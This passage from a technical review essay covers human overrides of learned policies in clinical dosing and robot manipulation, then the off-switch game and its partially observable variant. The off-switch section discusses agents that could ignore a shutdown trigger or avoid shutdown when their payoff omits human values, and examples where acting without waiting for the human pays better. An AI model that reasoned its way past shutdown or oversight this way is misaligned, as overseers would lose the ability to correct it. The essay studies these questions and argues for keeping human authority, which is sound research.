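| HIV, second study | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34 percent) | 8.8 (46 percent) |

In the diabetes simulator, one-step deferral does as well as the sequential method, because the effects of insulin appear quickly. In the first HIV study, the margins of error for sequential deferral and the expert alone overlap, so the benefit of sequential deferral there is that it achieves a similar result while deferring a third of the decisions to the expert. Sampling several models mattered most with the real data. With a single model, the reward in the first HIV study fell from 14.8 to 9.3.

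No clinician took part in these tests. A computed policy stood in for the expert in the simulator, and the HIV results are estimates from old records. The method also assumes that the state is fully visible, a serious limitation if clinicians see more than the record shows. In the two-drug example, the recorded difference of 15 points is more than five times its standard error. Almost every sampled model would favour the standard drug, so the program would not defer, even for the patients who most need the stronger one. This is because the sampling measures uncertainty from having too few records, not from a missing variable. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) refers to newer work by Ghoummaid and Shalit, and by Gao and Yin, that tries to allow for hidden confounding in deferral and in human-AI teams.

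### What an interval can certify

Steier advises developers with poor coverage to report interval estimates of a policy's value and to wait for more data before using the policy. An interval protects well against being misled by a small sample. For the 1,000 patients in the example, the 95 percent interval for the stronger drug's apparent effect on survival runs from −20.3 to −9.7 points. With 100,000 patients it would narrow to between −15.5 and −14.5, but the true effect is +7.5, which is outside both intervals.

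An interval that allowed for any hidden difference between the patients would have to cover every possible result of the treatment they did not receive. Anywhere from none to all of the patients on the standard drug might have survived on the stronger one, and vice versa, so the effect lies between −57.5 and +42.5 points. This range contains the true effect, but a clinician can't tell from it whether the override helps or harms. Narrowing it requires an experiment or an assumption about how strongly the hidden factor influences treatment.

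Using several estimators doesn't remove the problem. Zhao recommends reporting more than one, but warns that their agreement is only a diagnostic because they share assumptions. An interval for the average patient also gives little information about the few patients whose clinicians overrode the policy.

Antibiotics for urinary tract infections are an exception, because a laboratory can test the bacteria against several drugs, including those the patient never took. The results arrive days after the first prescription. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) trained policies on such results. If a clinician overrules one of these policies, the hospital can later check whether the rejected antibiotic would have worked for that patient. On past cases, the policies chose effective drugs more often than clinicians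 did and broad-spectrum drugs less often. But choosing an antibiotic is a single decision, and no laboratory test shows how a patient would have fared after five days of a different treatment.

### Trials and estimates from the past

Many reported advantages of learned policies over clinicians come from retrospective data. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* compares the model's and the treating clinicians' hourly insulin doses with those that two senior endocrinologists recommended afterwards. In one dataset, the model's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.9 units on average, and the treating clinicians' doses by 1.97. The endocrinologists had seen how each patient's glucose developed, so the result measures agreement with experts who had hindsight. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced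 anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* estimates its policy's returns from logged cases and uses a proxy for whether clinicians would accept the advice. Neither result shows what happens to a patient after a clinician refuses a recommendation.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes either to a program that recommended insulin doses every day or to senior physicians. Physicians reviewed the program's doses on their morning rounds and could change them. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time with the program and 73.6 percent with the physicians. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, lies above −6, the limit the trial had set for calling the program no worse.

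Chance decided which patients got the program, so hidden differences in illness can't explain this result as they explain the 67 and 82 percent. The result applies to the program together with the physicians who checked it. But they adopted 752 of its 760 recommendations, and eight refusals are far too few to show how well the program continues after a refusal. Even hundreds would not be enough, because physicians choose which doses to refuse, just as pilots choose which advisories to disregard. The adoption rate also doesn't show what dose a physician would have prescribed before seeing the program's recommendation.

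Zhao asks future studies to state when clinicians may override, how the analysis handles overrides, and whether recommendations change the data used for later training. To measure the effect of an override, a trial would also have to record the clinician's intended dose first and, where it differs from the recommended dose and both are acceptable, choose between them at random. Researchers already use such repeated randomisation for low-risk interventions like phone messages, but it would be unethical for many hospital treatments.

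## Robot manipulation: operators who take over and hand control back

An operator who takes over a robot arm may send hundreds of commands in a few seconds, whereas a physician who changes an insulin dose replaces one decision a day. The policy then resumes with the arm and the objects wherever the operator left them. Many of these policies learn by imitating recordings of people doing the task by remote control. Policies trained this way have no value function, so researchers can't calculate V* − Q* for a takeover and instead count how often the robot completes its task.

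### One takeover, step by step

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a robot arm has to pick up a pen and put it in a box. The arm's *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them in several rounds into a movement that suits the camera image and the arm's position. An operator stands by with a virtual-reality controller. If the gripper closes beside the pen and the arm moves toward the box without it, the operator presses a trigger to take control of the arm, steers the gripper back over the pen and releases the trigger. The policy continues from there.

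The switch to the operator can itself cause problems because the robot may jump if its hand and the operator's are in different positions. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) analyses this jump separately from how well operators work once they are in control. *I3L* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose commands change gradually from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds.

What a policy retains when the operator hands back control depends on its design. A policy that uses only the current image retains nothing from the takeover. Moletta and colleagues' policy is close to this: in a rice-scooping task with one camera, its input encodes two images and two arm positions, probably from the two latest frames. Such a short memory cannot be long out of date, but it also omits whatever the images do not show. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the example of a robot that has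 to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. If the operator washes the cup and hands back control, a policy whose input shows only a cup in the gripper may wash it again.

Suppose a window holds the last 32 frames the system recorded, at ten per second. A five-second takeover then fills it entirely with the operator's movements. If recording paused during the takeover, the window instead shows an empty gripper on its way to the box, followed immediately by a gripper over the pen, a jump that does not occur in ordinary demonstrations.

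Many policies also plan their actions in *chunks*. The policy in *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) predicts 100 actions at a time and executes 30 per second, so a full chunk covers 3.3 seconds. If an operator steps in after 40 actions, the other 60 may still be queued, all planned from an image that predates the takeover. If the robot executed them after the handback, position commands would pull the arm back to where the operator found it, and velocity commands would repeat the old movement from the new place. The robots in *I3L* avoid this by holding still until the policy has made a new plan from the corrected state.

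### Feeding the takeover into memory or resetting it

An exact belief tracker keeps running during a takeover. A learned memory is harder to handle, because several seconds of operator control may leave it in a state that the policy misreads. Resetting the memory avoids that risk but also discards correct information, such as which drawers the robot has already searched.

*RecastVLA* (2026) gives some idea of how large these losses can be. Its policy updates an internal state as it works through a task. On 50 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 67.7 percent of the time when the experimenters reset this state before every new chunk. Letting the state accumulate raised the success rate by 4.68 percentage points. Starting with a misleading state, formed during a different kind of task, reduced the rate to 60.4 percent, 7.3 points lower than with resets.

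As a rough guide, if a takeover leaves the memory either fully useful or as misleading as one from another task, keeping the memory is better than resetting it only if it is useful more than about 61 percent of the time. At a single handback, keeping a misleading memory would probably do less harm because the operator is working on the same task, and resetting a useful one would probably do less harm because the reset happens only once.

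The effect of a reset also fades. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) points out that a cleared memory refills from later observations, so the policy does not keep acting from the current image alone. In one of its tests, the experimenters clear a policy's memory, let the policy run for a fixed period and then restore a chosen part of the memory. If an operator drove the robot during that period, researchers could use the same procedure to compare feeding, resetting and restoring the memory after a takeover.

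### When people step in

The situation a policy inherits also depends on when people intervene. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight participants to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used its value function to score every step.

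People tended to take over after the robot's recent progress, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), had levelled off or turned negative. This quantity is the change in value over the last k steps. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best available action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

This fits poorly with the rule of Çelikok and colleagues, under which a person overrides an action if its expected loss exceeds the effort of stepping in. It also affects what a policy should learn from a takeover. An update that treats the takeover as a rejection of the latest proposed action may penalize the wrong action, because the operator may be responding to what happened over the last several seconds.

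Slow reactions could explain part of the result. Someone who notices a bad action but takes a second to respond would also take over after a drop in value, when the current action looks normal. The data are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people react instantly to single actions than against the idea that they react to them late.

The participants' corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions and often differed from those the learning policy eventually converged on. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people and policies end up using different methods, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An operator who lets go halfway through an approach from the left may leave a policy that grasps from the right in a position it has rarely encountered.

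### When to give control back

In *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020), the operator decides when to hand control back, after moving the robot to a state from which they believe the existing policy can finish the task. This requires the operator to know what the policy can do just after it has failed at something.

Tang and Zhi replace this judgement with a calculation. Their program stores encoded camera images from each moment of the training recordings, together with the 40 actions that followed. While the operator drives, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background. The program finds up to 16 stored moments that look most like the present one. For each arm, it then picks the three whose actions are closest to the policy's proposal. The arm with the poorer match determines the score. Control returns to the policy when both the images and the proposed actions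 match well enough twice in a row.

The thresholds come from six expert demonstrations that the policy did not train on. For the policy to regain control, the images and actions must each match better than in the worst 30 percent of moments in those demonstrations. Between 40 and 70 percent of the expert's moments would pass both tests. While the policy is in control, the limit is the worst 5 percent, so at least 90 percent of the expert's moments would pass both. Regaining control is therefore harder than keeping it, which stops control from switching back and forth.

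Moletta and colleagues leave the decision to the operator but examine a possible warning signal, the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures how far an encoded observation lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In one rice-scooping trial, the weakest policy's distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon left the bowl and the robot got stuck. The distances for two better policies started at about 40 and stayed much lower. But they also rose when the arm stopped abruptly and shook the camera, and policies with similar distances did not always perform equally well.

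The policy's next action can also be wrong when the image is familiar. Tang and Zhi tested this by having a robot open the lid of a box that they had moved by 5 centimetres. In ten trials, the full program returned control at the right moment every time. Without the check on actions, it did so in 56 percent of cases. LazyDAgger, an earlier method that returns control when the policy and the operator agree, never returned it, because the two disagreed throughout the recovery.

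Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 percent. The test also scored only when control switched. Returning control to the policy counted as correct if it happened after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid, whether or not the policy then opened the lid.

Designers can also prepare a policy for handovers from particular starting positions. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) does this for a software agent that delegates parts of a task to a learned policy. The policy succeeded 83.7 percent of the time from new starting poses, including some shifted by up to 4 centimetres. Without an explicit boundary, the agent either left the whole task to the policy or handed over control far from the policy's training data.

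### What the retraining studies measure

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi collected operator takeovers in two rounds and retrained the policy after each. Average success over seven tasks rose from 30.9 to 80.0 percent. The final figure comes from running the retrained policy 25 times on each task without human help, so it is not the success rate after an operator hands control back.

The result is good evidence that takeovers are useful training data. Ten more full demonstrations per task raised success to only 56.0 percent and took almost four times as much recording time as the takeovers. Moletta and colleagues found a similar benefit. When they replaced 40 of 60 demonstrations with takeovers and retrained the policy, it moved 49.2 grams of rice per trial instead of 41.0.

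In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged policy alongside retrained ones. They let a single policy fail at simulated tasks, and an annotator marked the interval in which each failure began. To produce the training data, a person took over at ten moments within the interval of each failure reserved for training and completed the task. The researchers then tested every policy on 384 other failures, restarting it from the middle of the marked interval with stored observations cleared and the action queue emptied.

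The table gives success rates within 1,200 steps. The recovery figures cover the 240 test failures at the three easiest difficulty levels, while the figures for normal starts cover all five levels.

| Further training | Success from failure states | Success from normal starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 percent | 43.9 percent |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5 percent | 46.2 percent |
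| Takeovers only | 51.9 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Demonstrations and takeovers | 45.3 percent | 27.5 percent |

Training on takeovers more than doubled the recovery rate but reduced success from normal starts by 30 points. Li and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the policy learning the slower movements of the operator's hand controller and often running out of time. The experiment had one operator, one original policy and one training run for each retrained policy.

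The 22.2 percent is roughly the success rate to expect if an operator stopped the robot, cleared its memory and let go. It is not a success rate after handback either, because nobody had corrected anything before the restart. It does show how far the unchanged policy was from continuing optimally. At the same three levels, the operator completed between 86 and 90 percent of attempts from the training failures within 1,800 steps, while the unchanged policy completed 23.2 percent from the test failures with the same limit. The two sets of failures are different, but the gap of about 65 points suggests that most of these situations were recoverable and that the policy could not recover from them.

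### Unchanged policies after a handback

A few studies keep the policy's weights fixed and let it continue after an intervention, but software intervenes instead of a person. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model supervised five fixed policies on the same 50 scenes. Each policy's success rate rose by eight to ten percentage points, or four to five scenes. In five of the failed recoveries, the policy could not find or select its target after the handback.

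*Back on Track* (2026) describes a program that intervenes briefly to return the robot to states from which its fixed policy can succeed. Success rose from 72.6 to 81.5 percent on ten simulated tasks, and from 40 to 60 percent on a real arm. In *Recova* (2026), retraining on human corrections raised average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent, and adding automatic recovery skills during operation raised it to 87.5 percent.

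These results show that an unchanged policy can benefit from an intervention, but not how often it succeeds after one. The overall success rate also depends on when the software steps in, how well it repairs the situation and where it hands over. A handover can also fail because the robot loses its grip. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) examines a software agent that shares control with a learned policy. It attributes 14 failures with one policy and 10 with another to an object slipping after control resumed without the grasp being maintained.

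None of these studies reports how often an unchanged policy completes its task after a person hands back control. Results from software that hands back control may not apply to human operators, because a program can choose handback points that suit the policy, whereas a person may let go when the scene merely looks right.

The simulator that Li and colleagues use could help fill this gap because it can restore the same state for every test. Experimenters could stop an operator a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a recovery and save the state at each point. They could then run the unchanged policy several times from each one, both with the takeover in its memory and with its memory reset.

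### Logs that keep proposed and executed actions apart

*Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a system that records every executed action and labels it as the human's or the policy's. The policy's memory must include the executed action, because omitting an override from memory hurt the tiger agent's performance more than the override itself did. Retraining also requires the executed action, because a policy trained on its own proposal instead of the operator's correction would learn to repeat its mistake. The log should still include the proposal, in a separate field, to show what the operator rejected.

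Labeling each command as either the policy's or the operator's doesn't cover every case. During the two-second transition in *I3L*, the executed command is a mixture of the two, so the log should also record the proportions. The field for the policy's proposed command may also contain a command the policy didn't propose. When the robot holds still while it waits for a new prediction, *I3L* does not treat the hold command as what the policy would have done. Treating it that way would make it look as if the policy had proposed stopping and the operator had disagreed.

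The log also has to show who completed each task. Suppose a policy completes 60 of 100 tasks alone, and an operator takes over and completes 36 of the other 40. The owner gets 96 finished tasks, but reporting a 96 percent success rate for the policy would count the operator's work as the policy's. If the operator took over every time, the reported rate could be high even with a useless policy.

*Recova* separates the episodes that the policy completed from those in which a person took over, and counts resumed work after a recovery as a new attempt. In the first of four training rounds on one task, people took over in seven of eight episodes. In the fourth, they took over in none of seven, and the policy completed six. In a later session, people were in control for only 11 percent of the time, but the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, or 71 percent. A low share of time under human control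 can therefore make a policy look more independent than it is.

Automatic help can hide a policy's weakness in the same way. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' *UniIntervene++* (2026), a program learns when to help a policy during training and when to return control. People controlled 0.77 percent of the training steps on average, but human and automatic interventions together made up 56 percent. The program regularly withholds its help for a while to test what the policy can do by itself. The policy passes if the arm makes enough progress without straying too far from a reference path, but Lin and colleagues do not count a pass as a completed task.

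An operator's log could also supply the missing success rate after handback if it recorded whether the policy or the operator finished each completed task after a takeover. It would have to include handbacks after which the policy failed or needed help again, because omitting them would inflate the rate.

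## The partially observable off-switch game: when the operator also sees only part of the state

A robot arm hands over control whenever the operator pulls the trigger because its designers built it that way. A more capable agent might be able to ignore the trigger. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. Safe interruptibility concerned what an agent learns from interruptions during training, whereas the agent in this game already knows the rules and only has to choose what to do.

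### Waiting for a human who knows the payoff

In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, U if the action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive.

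| Robot's choice | Payoff if U = +4 | Payoff if U = −6 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

In each column, waiting does as well as the better of the other two choices, so it is never worse than either, whatever the probabilities. It is strictly better whenever U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this advantage to the value of information, because the human's decision reveals the sign of U before the robot acts.

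The whole advantage of waiting comes from what the human knows. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would amount to choosing randomly between acting and switching off, which can't be better than always taking the better option. Likewise, in the tiger problem, an operator without private information could never raise the expected reward. If the human knows U but makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6p, which is less than acting at once when p exceeds 39 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

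For a normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the advantage of waiting over the robot's best other choice as

Δ = σ² · E[π'(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action with payoff U, and its slope π' measures how strongly her decision depends on the payoff. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain of U, σ² shrinks, which shrinks the first term. The robot is therefore hard to correct if it is overconfident, and it achieves little if it is underconfident.

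### When each side sees something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. The agent and the human each receive their own observation of a hidden state. They still share one payoff, waiting does not itself reduce that payoff, the game lasts one round, and both know its rules. The paper looks for an *optimal policy pair*, a rule of behaviour for each player that together give the highest expected payoff.

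In the File Deletion Game, an agent has obtained code to delete some of the human's files. The code is either legacy or modern, which only the agent can see. The human's operating system is either version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she can see. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
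| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops the agent. On version 2.0, running the code is worth +2 on average, so she lets the agent proceed. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human makes the same choices as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it works. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of rules does as well.

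The human is rational and the agent shares her goals exactly, yet the agent would be making a mistake if it waited for her when it saw legacy code. She can't tell legacy code from modern code, so she would stop it on version 1.0, where running it is worth +3, and let it run on version 2.0, where it fails. For an agent that sees legacy code, waiting is therefore worth −0.5, while running the code is worth +1.

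### How information affects waiting

Garber and colleagues call one side's observation *redundant* if it adds nothing about the state to what the other side has observed. If the agent's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always waits, and if the human's is redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits. Both results hold even when the better-informed side doesn't see the whole state. Other optimal pairs may exist, since an agent that knows what the human will decide can sometimes do the same thing itself for the same payoff.

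Between these extremes, the agent does not always wait more as the human learns more, as a variant of the File Deletion Game shows. The variant has three versions and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1, where it is worth −0.75 on average, and allows it on 2.0. The agent does best to wait for her decision with both types, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full version, she also allows code on 1.1, where the average is +0.5. She still stops type A on 1.0, where it works, but now allows it on 1.1, where it does harm, so the agent does better to run type A at once and wait only with type B. The expected payoff rises to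 1.33, but the agent waits half as often.

Giving the agent less information can also make it wait less. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a program whose author is either a novice or an expert, and only the author knows which. Attempting the fix always helps novices, but it helps experts only if there are many bugs. An agent that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits unless there are many, for a payoff of 1.83. An agent that can't tell "some" from "many" waits only when there are few, for a payoff of 1.67. It goes ahead otherwise because the fix would harm only an expert with "some" bugs, and only slightly.

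These results are compatible with Blackwell's theorem, which implies that more information never lowers a lone decision maker's best expected payoff. In both examples, more information raises the payoff and lowers only the frequency of waiting, which the theorem does not cover. Garber and colleagues derive a corresponding rule for optimal pairs from earlier work in game theory. One arrangement of observations is at least as good as another, for all payoffs and prior probabilities, exactly when adding noise to the first yields the second. The noise must affect each side's observation separately, although the two sides may share a random choice of which noise to add.

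Giving the human more information can lower the expected payoff if she ignores what the agent's decision to wait reveals. In one example, a human who can't distinguish two situations allows the action in both, and the agent switches itself off when it sees that the action could do harm. Once she can distinguish them, she always stops the action in one of them, even when it would have helped, and the expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out because she isn't the only one deciding and doesn't choose the best response to the agent's rule. More information for the agent never hurts in this version, since the agent can treat her fixed behaviour as part of the environment and the theorem then applies.

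### What communication changes

If the agent in the File Deletion Game could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait and let her make the right choice, for a payoff of 2. If she could tell the agent her version, it could reach the same payoff without ever waiting. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when one side can send a different message for each of its possible observations. If sending messages carries no penalty, allowing more of them never lowers the optimal payoff.

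A limited channel can still reduce waiting. In one example, the agent has three possible observations, two of them rare. Without messages, it always waits. With two messages, it assigns one to each rare observation and acts alone after the common one. If each rare observation has a probability of 1 percent, the agent waits 2 percent of the time. With three messages, it can report every observation, so it can go back to always waiting.

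However, the printed example contains a tie. With two messages, an agent can use the same message for the common observation and one of the rare ones, always wait, and still earn the same 9.75. Raising the example's smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, and the claim then holds.

Restricting the human's messages can also make the agent wait less often. In a game with 20 equally likely states, removing her only means of communication reduces waiting from 40 to 20 percent of cases, because the agent switches itself off more often.

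A decision to wait conveys information, but it helps only if the human understands what it means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grasp an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the bracket is bad, so she expects the grasp to be worth +49 and would approve it.

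The robot can go ahead or ask, but it can't cancel the grasp by itself. Asking reduces the shared payoff by 100. If the operator keeps her 30 percent estimate after the robot asks, she approves anyway, and asking only adds to the loss. A robot that maximizes the shared payoff then goes ahead even though it knows the bracket is bad. If both understand that the robot asks only about bad brackets, she stops the grasp and the loss is 100 instead of 840. The operator has to treat the robot's request as evidence, just as the agent in Tag did better when it treated the operator's suggestions as evidence.

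Over repeated rounds, she could also learn from the accidents. A grasp from a bad shelf drops or topples something 90 percent of the time, which never happens with a sound shelf. So she would usually recognise the problem after one grasp, but too late to prevent the first accident.

### Whether an override improves the outcome

Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game can stop the code at any time, whatever the agent does. The table shows the gain from stopping it, calculated from the human's observation alone, the agent's observation alone, and both together.

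| Code and version | Gain, from the agent's observation | Gain, from the human's observation | Gain, from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy on 1.0 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Legacy on 2.0 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Modern on 1.0 | 0 | +1 | +5 |
| Modern on 2.0 | 0 | −2 | −5 |

On version 1.0, a rational human stops the code in both cases, which gains 5 in one and loses 3 in the other. With legacy code on version 2.0, both sides calculate that stopping the code would be a mistake, although it would gain 1.

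Optimal continuation can hold in all four cases, whether the stop gained 5 or lost 3, so it is not evidence that this operator's override improved the outcome. V* − Q*, which corresponds to the second column of the table, is not evidence of this either.

In practice, the operator and the system often each have information the other lacks. A pilot may see the other aircraft, while ACAS X has received a message from that aircraft's own collision avoidance system. Neither observation is redundant, so the theorems do not determine whether the pilot or the system should decide. Showing the pilot the message would help if there is time to read it.

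Garber and colleagues' game also ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) concerns when to use limited human oversight over many steps, but Tong points out that it assumes full information. Tong says the main open problem is to combine private information with a state that changes over time. Most overrides in cockpits, hospitals and robot cells involve both.

### Expected payoff and retained authority

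An optimal pair gives the human the highest expected payoff by definition. On that measure, an agent that runs legacy code without waiting serves her well, and requiring it to always wait reduces her payoff from 1.75 to 1. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly.

The case for keeping human authority starts from doubt about the agent's goals or model. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff function may leave out things the human cares about. If it does, an agent that avoids shutdown to maximize that function may act against her wishes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* finds that a robot obeys less than it should when its model omits things a person values, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant extra features. The paper recommends that designers err on the side of obedience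 for now.

In the File Deletion Game, if the agent misreads the type of code with probability e, its optimal rule earns 1.75 − 2e. Always waiting still earns 1, because the human's decision does not depend on the agent's reading. Always waiting is therefore better once e exceeds 37.5 percent.

If a fault can do serious damage, much less doubt is enough to make always waiting the better policy. Suppose a faulty agent does damage of 100 when it acts alone, and the human would prevent all of it if the agent waited. Always waiting is then better once the chance of such a fault exceeds about 0.7 percent.

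This is still a calculation of expected payoff, but the designers, rather than the agent, have to make it, because an agent with a faulty model would use that model to decide whether to wait. Compulsory waiting does give the decision to whoever holds the switch, even a toddler, but the agent's judgement that its operator is no better than a toddler may also be wrong.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds human authority into the agent's objective. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, for deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and the task itself. If the task payoff lies between −B and B, the weights α₁ to α₅ must satisfy, among other conditions,

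α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

The agent then always waits, because no task payoff can outweigh deference. This holds whatever either side observes and even if the human sometimes errs, so the surprising effects of information on waiting disappear.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept every shutdown and still do harm on average, if the human fails to stop it. The expected payoff is at least zero if the human switches the agent off whenever her information favours doing so and shutdown is not itself harmful on average. Both conditions hold in the File Deletion Game, where always waiting earns 1.

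If the agent can report its whole observation accurately, always waiting earns the maximum payoff of 2, and human authority no longer lowers the payoff. This requires the human to have time to use the report, which a pilot with 20 seconds before a collision may not have.
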